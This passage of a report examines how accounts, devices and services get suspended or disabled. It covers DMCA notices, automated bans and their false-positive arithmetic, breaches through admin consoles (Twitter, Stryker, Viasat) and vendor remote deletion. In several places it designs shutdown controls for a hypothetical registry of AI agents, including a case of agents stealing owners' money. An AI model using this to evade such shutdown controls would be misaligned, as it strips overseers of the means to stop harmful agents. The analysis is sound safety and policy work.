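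Speed is easier to justify here than in most copyright disputes, because a victim cannot undo the exposure and more copies can spread every hour. But a 48-hour deadline gives a platform little time to check whether a person consented or whether the request is honest. Feiner (2026), in *America's dangerous, messy deepfakes crackdown is here*, warns that the law "could be a gift to government censors", which is a prediction about how officials might use it rather than a recorded case of misuse.

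Copyright liability can give internet providers a reason to disconnect customers accused of infringement. Cox Communications provides internet access to about six million subscribers. Over roughly two years, a company working for Sony and other music owners sent Cox 163,148 notices about connections associated with infringement. Sony complained that Cox had cut off only 32 subscribers for infringement but hundreds of thousands for failing to pay. Cox replied that its warnings and suspensions had ended 98% of the infringement identified. A jury ordered Cox to pay $1 billion.

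On 25 March 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for Cox in *Cox Communications, Inc., et al. v. Sony Music Entertainment et al*. The Court held that a provider is liable for contributing to its users' infringement only if it intended its service to be used for that purpose. The copyright owner must show that the provider encouraged infringement or offered a service tailored to it, not just that the provider knew about infringement and failed to stop it.

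Justice Sonia Sotomayor agreed that Cox was not liable but objected that the majority's rule "consigns the safe harbor provision to obsolescence". She argued that internet providers no longer face a realistic risk of liability, so they have no reason to act on notices. The majority answered that the DMCA creates defenses and does not make anyone liable. The practical change may be smaller than Sotomayor fears. In *Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Infringement Liability for Service Providers*, Perkins Coie expects most providers to keep following the DMCA for extra protection.

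Hosts have more reason than internet providers to act on takedown notices. The Court did not rule on vicarious liability, which applies to companies that profit directly from infringement and have the right and ability to supervise it. A host can also delete a single file, while Cox could only cut off a connection that a whole household or dormitory might share. Still, if the ruling made a successful lawsuit ten times less likely, the host in the earlier calculation would remove material only when the notice had more than a 40% chance of being valid, up from 6%.

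### A notice procedure for AI agents

Section 512 may already apply to copyright complaints about tools or AI agents listed in a registry. One of the section's safe harbors covers services that refer users to material elsewhere, including through a "directory" or an "index". The counter-notice steps apply only to material that a host stores for a subscriber. A registry that lists tools running on other companies' servers might therefore be able to delist one without telling its maker or offering a way to have it relisted.

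A registry that copied the fuller procedure for hosts would still restore agents slowly. Suppose it received 10,000 notices a year and one in 25 named the wrong agent, the same share as the mismatched requests in 2013. It would disable 400 unrelated agents, each for at least ten business days even if the owner objected immediately. Businesses that relied on those agents would lose them too. Under a repeat-offender rule, the registry could disable all of an owner's agents after several unverified complaints.

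The registry could do better by matching how quickly it acts to the harm alleged. If an agent is emptying bank accounts, the registry needs to suspend it immediately and have a person review the decision within hours. If the complaint is that an agent's code infringes a copyright, the registry can usually wait for the agent's owner to reply. The registry would also need to establish who is complaining. Several online services told Urban and colleagues that first-time and occasional senders were the most likely to send bad notices, and some services always had a person check these senders' notices. Limiting the number of notices from each account would not be enough, because one attacker can open 65 accounts.

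## Automated suspensions and coordinated abuse reports

Most account suspensions involve no legal complaint. Software flags an account for breaking the provider's own rules, and the provider locks it. In the first half of 2025, platforms made 99% of their moderation decisions in the EU to enforce their own terms rather than to remove material reported as illegal, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). The provider writes the rule, detects the violation, imposes the penalty and usually decides the first appeal.

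### From a flag to a locked account

A suspension often starts with a classifier, a program that scores a post, file or pattern of activity by how closely it resembles a violation. A score above a threshold set by the provider triggers a penalty or sends the account to a reviewer. Reports from other users can start the same process, and some systems act when the number of reports passes a threshold.

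Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, can permanently ban an account in two ways, according to the Oversight Board's *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures* (2026). Meta set up the Board to review its decisions. Violations earn strikes, which expire after a year, and Meta disables an account that collects too many. It also disables an account for a single "egregious" violation, such as posting child sexual exploitation material. Users may struggle to tell how close they are to a penalty, because one Meta web page lists a 30-day restriction after five strikes and another page lists it after ten.

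Harmless activity can trigger an account lock if it is unusual. On 17 October 2026, Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, a US protest coalition, for about 90 minutes at the height of a national day of action. Administrators could not get back in for several hours. Meta first blamed unusually high rates of posting, sharing or commenting (Wallace, 2026, *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway*). The next day it said its security systems had detected a Claude tool reading profiles and posts in intense bursts, and that the suspension was a mistake. AI agents often work in bursts like these, so people who use them may run into such limits more often than people who don't.

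Software bugs can also cause wrongful bans. One in Discord's safety systems may have caused around 8,200 between May and July 2026, Washenko (2026) reported in *A bug in Discord's safety systems incorrectly banned accounts since May*.

The last step is the appeal, which may also be automated. In March 2026 Meta flagged Camille Hanson's accounts for fraud and deception. Hanson ran an English-teaching business with nearly a million followers. Meta rejected her appeal a week later and told her she could not request another review, according to The Next Web's *Meta's AI is deleting accounts* (2026).

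### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose a platform has 100 million accounts, 10,000 of which break a rule, and its detector flags 99% of the offenders and 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag 9,900 offenders and 99,990 innocent users, so only about 9% of its flags would be correct.

If a share *p* of accounts break the rule, and the detector catches a share *s* of them and wrongly flags a share *f* of the rest, the share of flags that are correct is *sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)). When offenders are rare, *f* matters far more than *s*. For example, if one account in 10,000 breaks the rule and the detector wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, only 9% of its flags would be correct even if it caught every offender. For half the flags to be correct, it could wrongly flag only about one innocent account in 10,000.

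The platform could raise the threshold. Suppose the detector then catches 90% of offenders and wrongly flags 0.01% of the rest. The number of innocent users flagged falls to 9,999, but the number of offenders missed rises from 100 to 1,000.

A second check can do better, because reviewers look only at the 109,890 flagged accounts. Suppose they confirm 95% of the correct flags and 5% of the wrong ones. About 5,000 innocent users then lose their accounts, and 495 offenders are cleared. At five minutes per account, the review would take about 9,200 hours, or roughly a year's work for five people.

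That result assumes that the reviewer's mistakes are independent of the detector's. Suppose half the wrong flags come from material that misleads both the detector and the reviewer, such as a medical photograph that looks like abuse out of context. If the reviewer confirms all of those flags and 5% of the rest, about 52,500 innocent users lose their accounts.

| How the platform decides | Offenders missed | Innocent users suspended | Suspensions that are right |
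|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 100 | 99,990 | 9% |
| Detector with a higher threshold | 1,000 | 9,999 | 47% |
| Detector, then an independent reviewer | 595 | about 5,000 | 65% |
| Detector, then a reviewer whom the same material misleads | 595 | about 52,500 | 15% |

Software raises fewer false flags when it only looks for copies of known images, by comparing digital fingerprints called hashes. From January to June 2026, Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to the US clearing house for child exploitation, and 12,614 of them came from hash matching, according to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). A classifier for new images produced another 2,018. Because hash matching only finds known images, it cannot detect new abuse, and it would flag a parent's new photograph only by a rare coincidence.

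### When the second check repeats the mistake

In February 2021 Google disabled the account of a San Francisco father, identified only as Mark, who had photographed his toddler's genitals for a doctor. His phone had automatically backed up the pictures to Google's servers, according to The New York Times' *A dad took photos of his naked toddler for the doctor* (2022). Google reported him to the authorities, and its employees looked through all his family photos, according to the digital rights group EFF. The police obtained his messages, searches and location data and concluded that no crime had occurred. Gizmodo reported that Mark appealed again with the police report and Google refused again. Google kept the account closed even after the Times asked about the case.

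Google's staff were a second check, but the police had much more evidence of why Mark had taken the pictures. Having another reviewer look at the same image adds little if the image itself is misleading. Asking the account holder for an explanation, and being willing to believe it, would help more.

The Instagram suspensions of 2025 included a similar failure. More than 500 users told the BBC that Meta had wrongly banned them, often for supposed child sexual exploitation. Ryan, a former teacher in London whose name the BBC changed, lost his account in May. According to the BBC's *Angry, confused and worried about police*, a human moderator apparently rechecked the case in June and agreed with the ban. Instagram apologized and restored his account at the end of July, but banned him again hours after the BBC asked Meta about his case. Meta acknowledged a problem with Facebook Groups but denied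 a wider one.

Anthropic made a comparable mistake in April 2026, when it suspended more than 60 Claude accounts at Belo, an Argentine financial technology company. Anthropic told Belo that its team had reviewed the automated findings, according to NDTV's *Anthropic's Claude shut down firm without explanation*. Belo's chief executive later described the suspension as a false positive. Employees had lost the integrations and conversation histories they used every day. Belo regained access to them after 15 hours, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* (2026).

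By June 2026, Meta had replaced people with language models for about half of its review requests, Wallace reports. Meta says the models make 13% fewer errors than human reviewers and catch 10% more violations, and that its older tools imposed the five bans *The New York Times* asked about. In the example above, 13% fewer false flags would still leave about 87,000 innocent users flagged. A model that reviews appeals may also repeat the original mistake if it was trained on similar data.

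### How one lock spreads

Large providers often keep one status for each customer and have every product check it at login. A provider can therefore close a customer's email, storage and payments over one suspicious photo. Mark lost years of emails, contacts and photos, and he also lost his phone number because his phone plan was with Google. Other websites often send login codes to an email address or phone number, so someone who loses both can be locked out of those sites too.

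Providers also link separate accounts, partly to keep banned users from coming back. In the case before the Oversight Board, a man had threatened a journalist, and Meta disabled his other accounts, two of which had also targeted her. When the original ban is wrong, this practice extends the error to the user's other accounts. Some users told the Board that they had opened a new account to pay for customer support, and that Meta then disabled it for evading the ban.

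A ban does not always extend to every linked service. One company reportedly lost its Claude team plan while its API keys kept working, according to *Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs and billing separately*. This helps a wrongly banned customer, but it would also let an agent using those keys keep running after a justified ban. Anthropic also lets individual users banned for breaking its usage policy log in to export their data, which reduces the harm from a mistaken ban but does not restore the service.

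Wrongly suspending a hosting company also affects its customers. On 19 May 2026, Google Cloud wrongly suspended the account of Railway, which runs other companies' software and has about three million users. According to *Incident Report* (Khanduri and De Arkland, 2026), the suspension was part of an automated action against many accounts, and Google gave no warning. Railway regained access to its account within 20 minutes of the first alarm, but the outage lasted about eight hours because its disks, computers and network each had to recover separately.

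Railway also ran customers' software on Amazon's cloud and on its own machines. That software kept running, but Railway's network relied on a service at Google to find it. When the network's saved routes expired, nobody could reach the software. Customers also could not retrieve their database backups, according to InfoQ's *Google Cloud Suspends Railway's Production Account, Causing Eight-Hour Platform-Wide Outage* (2026). As Railway recovered, it retried so many requests at once that GitHub, a code-hosting service, limited its connections, which blocked some logins. Railway has since decided to use Google only as a backup. Google had not publicly explained the suspension when InfoQ reported on it.

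An automated deletion in 2024 did more lasting damage. Google staff had left one field blank when they set up a private cloud for UniSuper, an Australian pension fund with more than 600,000 members. The system therefore gave the cloud a one-year term and deleted everything in it when the term ended. Google Cloud's *Sharing details on a recent incident impacting one of our customers* (2024) explains that Google warns customers before deletions they request, but UniSuper had not requested this one and received no warning.

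UniSuper's online services were inaccessible for nine days, according to iTnews' *UniSuper's Google cloud deletion traced to "blank parameter" in setup*. Its private cloud spanned two zones, which helps when one zone fails but not when the provider deletes the whole cloud. Contrary to some early reports, backups in a separate Google storage service survived, and UniSuper used them, along with another company's backup software, to rebuild.

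### Coordinated reports and forged complaints

People who want an account suspended can organize others to report it, or report it themselves from many accounts they control. Some charge a fee and promise to get a target banned. Their success rate is hard to establish, since sellers have reason to exaggerate and platforms rarely reveal what triggered a particular ban.

Automated suspension is vulnerable when it treats the number of reports as a measure of guilt. If one viewer in 10,000 objects to a post, an account with a million viewers will collect 100 reports without any campaign against it. A platform can correct for audience size, but a few coordinated reports will then be enough to suspend a small account. A hundred reports coordinated by one person are no better evidence than a single report. Platforms can reduce the danger by giving more weight to reports from people whose past reports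 proved accurate, and by using report counts to decide what to review first rather than what to suspend.

False reporters seem to face little risk. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) lets platforms suspend people who repeatedly send clearly unfounded notices or appeals. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* reports that in the second half of 2025, very large platforms imposed only 438 suspensions for unfounded notices but more than 1.65 million for unfounded appeals, almost all of them on YouTube. Spammers who appeal every removal may explain much of the gap. The figure for notices may also leave out reports made under platforms' own rules, since the DSA's notice procedure covers illegal content.

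Penalties for false reporters would not have stopped a 2024 campaign against Tor, an anonymity network that passes traffic through relays run by volunteers. An attacker sent suspicious traffic with forged return addresses, so that it appeared to come from Tor's relays. Automated systems detected the traffic and sent the companies hosting the relays complaints that were mistaken but not deliberately false.

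According to *Defending the Tor network* (gus, 2024), a post on the Tor Project's blog, the attack began on 20 October, and investigators found its source and had it shut down on 7 November. A few relays went offline temporarily. Tor's users noticed no effect, but some relay operators still had to persuade their hosts to reinstate them after the attack ended. A host can check this kind of complaint against its own traffic records, because the forged traffic never left its network.

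### What appeal rates can and cannot show

Platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed in the DSA's first two years, according to the European Commission. Maynard puts the rate for the second half of 2025 at 39%, including partial reversals, with a range from 9.6% at YouTube to 93.5% at the online retailer SHEIN. Google Search received 17.8 million complaints and disclosed no outcomes. Most of these decisions concern posts, products or links, so the rates do not measure how often platforms wrongly suspend accounts.

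EU users can also go to an independent dispute body, whose rulings are not binding. Platforms lost 85.5% of the disputes that these bodies decided in the second half of 2025, but that figure may reflect missing evidence more than wrong decisions by the platforms. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) states that 72% of the Centre's roughly 10,300 decisions between April 2025 and March 2026 went to the user by default because the platform had not supplied the disputed content. Users won 88% of all decisions, but 59% of those in which the Centre could examine the content.

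The Centre could examine fewer than 150 of more than 5,000 eligible disputes over account suspensions, and it overturned 35% of the suspensions it examined. Its decisions of all kinds took 65 days on average, a long time for a business to wait for an account it depends on.

The AI developer Anthropic publishes comparable figures. From January to June 2026, it banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, equal to about 11% of appeals and 0.4% of bans. In the previous six months, about 3% of appeals had succeeded. The increase could reflect more mistaken bans, stronger appeals or more lenient reviewers.

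The base-rate example shows why neither percentage measures how many suspensions are wrong. Suppose the platform suspends every account its detector flags, 5% of suspended users appeal, and the platform restores half of the innocent ones who appeal and none of the offenders. It would grant about 45% of appeals and reverse about 2% of all suspensions, even though 91% of the suspensions were wrong. If most innocent users never appeal, because they expect to lose or don't know how, the figures don't count their suspensions as mistakes.

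Reversals can also depend on who asks. Meta restored several of the accounts in the BBC's report soon after the BBC contacted its press office. A reversal may itself be a mistake if it puts an offender back online.

### What automated enforcement prevents

Google filed more than 600,000 reports of child abuse material in 2021 and disabled more than 270,000 accounts as a result, according to IAPP's *Google child abuse image detecting tool reports parents sending medical photos* (2022). In July 2025 Meta said it had removed 635,000 accounts over sexualized comments and imagery involving children. These totals inevitably include some mistakes, but human reviewers could not search billions of private files for such material. The harm to a child from a missed case can also be far worse than the loss of an account.

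Platforms miss many violations as well. When users complained to Appeals Centre Europe that a platform had left harmful content up, the Centre disagreed with the platform in 63% of the cases it reviewed, compared with 52% when the platform had taken content down. These figures suggest that making the detectors more lenient would be a poor remedy, though they don't establish which error is more common overall, because users choose which disputes to bring.

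In the journalist's case, Meta failed to act promptly on two posts showing a bullseye over her face. It disabled the account only after she complained through Meta employees she knew. The Oversight Board upheld the ban but criticized the delay. It also objected that Instagram has no penalty between barring a user from live broadcasts and permanently removing the account. The Board suggested making an account read-only for a fixed period, which would stop new threats without destroying what the owner had built.

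Prompt human review after an automatic lock would also limit the harm. During Brazil's 2026 election, Meta told the electoral court that a person would review any automatic restriction on the presidential campaigns' advertising accounts within two hours. Extending that promise to every user would take far more reviewers, but a provider could prioritize accounts that many other people depend on, such as a hosting company's.

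## Insiders and intruders with administrator access

Services that suspend accounts automatically usually also have an administrative console where staff can lock, change or delete accounts manually. Companies use similar consoles to manage their laptops and phones. An administrator logs in, selects devices and chooses a command such as "wipe". A server sends the command to each device, where management software carries it out. This lets an employer erase a stolen laptop remotely.

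Such a console is a shutdown mechanism, even if its buyers think of it as a maintenance tool. Like the electricity meters with a remote off switch, a managed device can verify that a command is authentic but not who gave it. Anyone who gets into the console may be able to disable every device it manages without installing malware on any of them. Antivirus programs may detect nothing, because the command is legitimate.

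### The Twitter breach of July 2020

On the afternoon of 14 July 2020, hackers began calling Twitter employees and claiming to be from the company's IT help desk. SecureWorld (2020) quotes the investigation report by the New York State Department of Financial Services (DFS), which regulates several cryptocurrency companies whose accounts the hackers later took over. The callers said they were following up a problem with the employee's VPN, the encrypted connection that staff used to reach internal systems from home. VPN trouble had been common since Twitter moved to remote work in March, so the story was plausible. The callers also knew personal details about the employees, which helped win their trust.

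The hackers sent each employee to a copy of Twitter's VPN login page at a similar web address. As the employee typed in a password, the hackers entered it on the real page. This triggered a request for the employee to confirm the login, because Twitter's multifactor authentication required a second proof of identity besides the password. Some employees confirmed it. Four gave up their login details, according to Cooley (2020), in *Superintendent Linda Lacewell Announces Release of New York State Department of Financial Services' Report*.

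Twitter's *An update on our security incident* (2020) explains that some of the employees the hackers first targeted could not use the account tools. The hackers used those employees' logins to study the company's procedures, then targeted colleagues who had more access. The tools could change an account's settings and give someone else control of it. Two former employees said that more than a thousand staff and contractors had been able to use the tools earlier that year (Menn, Paul and Satter, 2020, *Sources Say More Than 1,000 People at Twitter Had Ability to Aid*).

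An intruder is more likely to gain access when more people have it. Suppose a phishing campaign has a one-in-1,000 chance of deceiving any given person. Its chance of deceiving at least one person is 63% if it targets 1,000 people and about 2% if it targets 20.

The hackers who broke into Twitter in July 2020 began by selling coveted usernames. On the afternoon of 15 July they posted a bitcoin scam from the accounts of cryptocurrency companies, and then from those of Joe Biden, Warren Buffett, Apple and others. They targeted 130 accounts, tweeted from 45, opened the private messages of 36 and downloaded the data of seven. Their victims lost more than $118,000. The New York State Department of Financial Services (DFS) blamed Twitter's weak internal controls and noted that the company had gone seven months without a chief information security officer.

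Twitter's response silenced far more accounts than the hackers had used. The company temporarily stopped verified accounts, those whose owners' identity it had confirmed, from tweeting, and locked accounts whose passwords had recently changed. Engadget's *Twitter temporarily disabled tweets from verified accounts* (2020) pointed out that verified accounts belonged to emergency services and transit alert systems as well as celebrities. The hackers had not touched the account of the National Weather Service office in Lincoln, Illinois, but according to WGLT's *Twitter Hack Response Takes Out Weather Service Account During Tornado Scare*, it sent no original tweets between 4:49 and 7:38 p.m., while tornado warnings were in effect. HSToday reported that other weather offices across Missouri and Illinois were silent too.

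The Lincoln office could still retweet, so it shared messages from another Weather Service program. It also kept posting on its website and Facebook page. Its warning coordinator, Chris Miller, told WGLT that "the best preparedness plans do NOT have a single point of failure."

Twitter had reason to impose such a broad block, since it did not yet know which other accounts the hackers could reach, and a single false message can do serious damage. In 2013, a hijacked Associated Press account announced that bombs had hit the White House, and share prices briefly crashed (DSHR's Blog, 2020). An exemption for emergency services would have protected the weather offices, but it would also have let the hackers issue a false tornado warning if they had reached one of those accounts.

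After the breach, Twitter sharply restricted employees' access to internal tools. It warned that it would therefore be slower to help users and to review reported tweets. Giving fewer people access made another breach less likely, but it also delayed action against accounts that broke the rules.

### Employees who misuse their access

An insider may be able to misuse a shutdown control without deceiving anyone. On 2 November 2017, a customer support worker on his last day at Twitter deactivated President Trump's account. He later said he had started the process after a user reported the account and had not expected it to go through. Deactivation hides an account without immediately erasing it, so Twitter was able to restore the account after 11 minutes.

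A car dealership in Austin, Texas, sold vehicles on credit and fitted them with a box under the dashboard. If a customer fell behind on payments, staff could use a website to disable the ignition or sound the horn. In early 2010, customers who had paid on time began to find that their cars would not start or that the horns were blaring at night. Some missed work or called tow trucks, and the dealership at first suspected mechanical faults.

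Police said a laid-off dealership worker had disabled more than 100 cars. The dealership had closed his account, but he got in with a colleague's login. He started by looking up particular customers, then found a list of all 1,100 cars and worked down it in alphabetical order. The shutdowns continued for about five days, until the dealership reset every employee's password. The box could prevent a car from starting but could not stop one that was already moving, which limited the danger.

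### Attacks through device-management systems

The largest recent case involved Stryker, a US company that makes surgical equipment and hospital beds. On 11 March 2026, attackers took over an administrator's account and used it to create a Global Administrator account, which has the widest powers in Microsoft's business software. They then used Intune, Microsoft's device-management service, to send wipe commands to nearly 80,000 devices between 5:00 and 8:00 a.m. UTC. Paganini (2026) gives this account in *Attack on Stryker's Microsoft environment wiped employee devices without malware*, relying on an anonymous source quoted by the news site BleepingComputer. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) also relied on an anonymous source for the use of Intune, and cited an employee's claim that staff with Outlook on their personal phones had lost the data on those too.

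Handala, a group that many researchers consider a front for Iranian state hackers, claimed to have wiped more than 200,000 systems. Attackers have reason to exaggerate, so the lower figure is more credible. Neither figure comes from Stryker, however.

Stryker's *Customer Updates* (2026) at first reported no sign of malware, but on 23 March the company said investigators had found a malicious file that the attackers used to run commands and hide their activity. The file could not spread, so the finding is consistent with the reports that the wipes went through Intune. The attack halted manufacturing, ordering and shipping, and hospitals had to reschedule some operations that needed custom-made implants. Stryker's medical products kept working because they did not depend on its internal Microsoft systems. According to MassDevice (2026), the company said in a filing on 9 April, four weeks after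 the attack, that it was fully operational again. MedTech Dive (2026) reported that the company also expected the attack to materially affect its first-quarter results.

Mobile Guardian, a company whose app let schools filter websites and limit screen time on students' devices, suffered two intrusions in 2024. In April an intruder exploited poor password practices to enter its management portal and stole personal data. The portal could not change settings on students' devices, so the intruder could not disable any. On 4 August an attacker wiped iPads belonging to customers in several countries. In Singapore the attack erased 13,000 devices, about 8% of those used by secondary students, according to the Ministry of Education's *Mobile Guardian Device Management Application* (2024). Investigators found a new vulnerability in Mobile Guardian's system that could have allowed one person to carry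 out the attack.

The ministry sent more than 300 extra engineers and other staff to schools, and all the devices were working again by the end of August, though about one in six had lost some data. Mobile Guardian shut down its own servers to contain the attack, and the ministry removed the app, and with it the shutdown mechanism, from every student's iPad and Chromebook. Schools had used the app to block gambling and pornography, and now had to rely on Google's web filter and Apple's parental controls while the ministry looked for a replacement.

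Viasat's KA-SAT satellite network provided internet access in Europe and parts of the Middle East. On 24 February 2022, as Russian troops invaded Ukraine, hackers disabled 40,000 to 45,000 of its 110,000 to 120,000 modems, according to CyberScoop's *Satellite hack on eve of Ukraine war was a coordinated, multi-pronged assault*. The hackers had entered through a VPN that administrators used to reach the servers controlling the network. The United States and European governments blamed Russia for the attack.

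Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022) attributes the attack to a misconfigured VPN and describes "legitimate, targeted management commands" that overwrote essential data in the modems' memory. Viasat's security chief, Mark Colaluca, added in 2023 that the hackers had logged in with a working credential after several failed attempts. They then used the software update server to send the modems a program that erased them, according to The Record's *NSA, Viasat say 2022 hack was two incidents*. Unlike the attackers at Stryker, they put malicious software on the devices, but they delivered it through the operator's own channel.

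The hackers also hindered the recovery by flooding Viasat's servers with more than 100,000 requests in five minutes, so modems that had dropped off the network could not rejoin it. Viasat stabilized the network within several days, but thousands of the disabled modems never came back online, and the company had shipped nearly 30,000 replacements by 30 March. In Germany, 5,800 wind turbines lost their connection to the manufacturer's remote monitoring. Reconnecting 95% of them took nearly eight weeks, according to Modern Power Systems' *Enercon turbines disrupted by satellite cyber attack* (2022). The damage was limited to one consumer section of KA-SAT, and the government and aviation customers whom Viasat managed directly kept their service.

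### Logins that a fake page cannot capture

A hardware login key would probably have made the phone calls to Twitter fail. The key is a small device that uses a stored secret to sign a challenge from the website. The signature covers the site's address, so a signature made on a copied page doesn't work on the real site. Google told KrebsOnSecurity in 2018 that attackers had not successfully phished any of its more than 85,000 employees on their work accounts since it began requiring such keys in early 2017, DSHR's Blog notes. Twitter later issued keys to its staff, according to Tech Newsday's *Twitter Employees Required To Use Security Keys After Hack*.

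Attackers have adapted by targeting the process of setting up secure logins. *Passkey-themed social engineering leads to identity and cloud compromise* (Ramakrishnan, Vaghela and colleagues, 2026) describes hackers who lure victims with messages about passkeys, a phishing-resistant replacement for passwords, and then give themselves a lasting way through the victim's multifactor login. A help desk that issues a new key to anyone who claims to have lost one creates a similar weakness.

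Keys also protect only people's logins. Programs usually log in with stored credentials. Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) describes state-backed hackers who used an AI agent system to speed up a supply-chain attack, then abused application credentials at many organizations. A key would not have stopped the Twitter support worker, who was entitled to log in, or an attacker who exploited a flaw in Mobile Guardian's software.

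### Requiring a second person's approval

Two-person approval holds one administrator's order until another administrator approves it. A week after the Stryker attack, CISA (2026), the US government's cybersecurity agency, urged organizations to turn this on in Intune for wipes and other high-impact actions. It also recommended giving each administrator only the permissions the job requires, and only over the devices it concerns. After the Twitter breach, a security specialist similarly argued for cross-checking changes to trusted accounts in Dark Reading's *Twitter Breach Highlights Privileged Account Security Issue*.

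A second approver might well have prevented the deactivation of President Trump's account, since a colleague would have had to agree to it. The requirement protects less against intruders, because an attacker who has deceived one employee learns how to deceive the next, as happened at Twitter. Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance of taking over any one administrator's account. If the takeovers are independent, the chance of controlling two particular accounts is 0.01%. If taking over the first raises the chance of taking over the second to 20%, the chance of controlling both is 0.2%, which is 20 times as high.

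An intruder who can create administrator accounts may also be able to create the second approver. The attackers at Stryker reportedly created a Global Administrator account, so requiring a second approval only for wipes might not have stopped them. The approval rule also has to cover creating administrator accounts and changing the rule itself. Even then, it won't stop an attacker who uses a software flaw to send commands without approval.

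Requiring approval can also cause a missed halt if no approver answers at 3 a.m. Adding more approvers makes it easier to reach one but gives an attacker more people to deceive. Someone who approves fifty routine requests a day will probably stop reading them, so it makes sense to require approval only for orders that are large or hard to reverse.

### A cap of 1,000 agents per order

A system can also limit how many devices one order reaches. Suppose the software for the hypothetical registry of one million AI agents rejects any order that names more than 1,000 of them. An intruder with one administrator's login could no longer disable every agent with a single order, but could still do it with 1,000 orders, which would take less than 17 minutes at one order per second.

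The cap therefore needs a limit on frequency as well. Suppose the registry accepts at most one order every ten minutes, counted across all administrators so that an intruder gains nothing by using several accounts. If staff notice the intruder and close the account after 25 minutes, the intruder will have sent three orders and disabled 3,000 agents, or 0.3% of the total. Disabling all one million would take almost a week.

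Suppose 50,000 agents built on one model start sending their owners' money to a thief. Stopping them takes 50 orders, and the last goes out eight hours and ten minutes after the first. If each agent loses $10 an hour until it stops, the wait costs the owners about $2 million. The table shows how the result changes with the size of the cap.

| Agents per order | Agents an intruder disables in 25 minutes | Time to stop 50,000 harmful agents |
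|---|---|---|
| 100 | 300 | about 3.5 days |
| 1,000 | 3,000 | 8 hours 10 minutes |
| 10,000 | 30,000 | 40 minutes |
| No cap | 1,000,000 | immediate |

The registry can avoid much of this conflict by letting two administrators jointly exceed the cap. If the second responds within 15 minutes, all 50,000 agents stop at that point, and the losses fall to about $125,000. An intruder would need to control two accounts to do the same. While waiting for the second administrator, staff could use the ordinary orders to stop the agents moving the most money.

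Intruders can also choose their targets. Viasat's attackers went after specific terminals, according to Colaluca. Shutting down a thousand agents that schedule hospital operations may do more harm than shutting down 100,000 that sort personal email, so a cap on the number of agents shut down does not firmly limit the harm. A registry could set a lower cap for agents that many people depend on, but those agents would then be slower to stop if they were causing harm.

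An administrator who can raise the cap can defeat it. The email providers and banks that enforce the registry's orders could apply the cap themselves by rejecting any new status list that disables more than 1,000 additional agents. They would then need a way to recognize a genuine emergency order, such as a signature that several key holders must produce together.

### Delay, notice and recovery

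A delay like the fourteen-day warning proposed for electricity meters suits orders that are hard to reverse. An employer could lock a missing laptop immediately, notify its user, and wipe it an hour later unless someone objects. A skilled thief might extract some data during that hour, but an intruder with access to the console could at first only lock devices, not erase them. The registry could likewise suspend an agent immediately and wait a day before deleting its credentials and stored data.

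Advance notice of an order is useful only when someone is on duty to read it and has the authority to cancel the order. The wipes at Stryker began at about 1 a.m. in Michigan, where the company has its headquarters, so an hour's delay would have needed a night shift with that authority. The delay also fails if the intruder can switch it off, so any change to that setting should itself be delayed by an hour.

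If intruders change the administrators' passwords, the organization needs another way in. Stryker wrote that its teams had acted quickly "to not only regain access but to remove the unauthorized party", which suggests they had lost some control of their systems. A separate recovery account provides break-glass access, which is emergency access that bypasses the normal controls and leaves a record for later review. The organization might keep the account's hardware key in a safe and have any login alert the whole security team. The account should not depend on the ordinary login service or on a phone that the console can wipe.

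A recovery account can restore control of the console but not erased data. Some students in Singapore lost work permanently because they had never backed up their devices. The account also attracts thieves, since it bypasses the approvals and delays that protect the rest of the system. An organization can reduce that risk by letting the account cancel orders and restore administrators but not wipe devices.

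## Remote disabling by the vendor of a product or service

A company can often disable a product long after selling it. Its engineers may have built in this ability, and its contract with the buyer may permit its use. Such a shutdown is harder to judge than an intruder's, because the vendor and the customer may disagree about whether the vendor had the right to do it.

### How a vendor keeps control after the sale

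The most direct method is a remote command. The product periodically contacts the vendor's server, which can reply with an order to lock the product or delete a file. With an online check, the product runs only while the server authorizes it. License servers do the same for software. They issue a program a temporary license, for example for thirty days, and the vendor disables the program by not renewing the license.

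Signed updates can give a vendor more control. If a product installs only software that carries the vendor's digital signature, the vendor can add a lock and the owner cannot install a version without it. The lock may not need a network connection, because software can stop a machine on a certain date, after a certain distance or at a certain place without anyone sending a command at the time.

A product can also stop working because the vendor switches off a server it depends on. The vendor may only want to save money and may have no dispute with any customer, but the shutdown affects every unit. A vendor can reverse a disable command with one message, but reviving a product whose server has gone requires someone to run the server again or rewrite the product's software, and a bankrupt vendor will do neither. The harm depends on whether the designers made the product fail open, so that it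 keeps working without its online features, or fail closed, so that it becomes useless.

### Deleted books and a dead smart-home hub

eWeek's *Amazon CEO Bezos Apologizes for Orwell Deletion from Kindle* (2009) reported that around 16 July 2009, owners of Amazon's Kindle e-reader found that their copies of George Orwell's *1984* and *Animal Farm* had disappeared and that Amazon had refunded the price. According to International Business Times' *Amazon CEO*, one of Amazon's publishing partners had sold the books without the rights to them, and Amazon deleted them after the rights holder complained. A bookshop that had unknowingly sold pirated paperbacks could not have taken them back from its customers' homes.

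The deletion affected fewer than 2,000 Kindles. Justin Gawronski, a high school student, had been taking notes on *1984* for a summer assignment. The notes survived but made no sense without the text. The ABA Journal reported that he sued, contending that Amazon had not told him it could remove books he had bought. Amazon's chief executive, Jeff Bezos, called the deletion "stupid, thoughtless, and painfully out of line with our principles".

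Amazon settled the lawsuit for $150,000, which went to the plaintiffs' lawyers. It also promised not to delete or modify books remotely on Kindles bought and used in the United States, according to Gizmodo's *Kid Who Sued Amazon Wins*. Duncan's *Amazon to Fork Out $150,000 for Unbooking Kindles* lists the exceptions: a court or regulator's order, malware in the book, a customer's request for a refund, and a customer's failure to pay. Amazon kept the technical ability to delete books.

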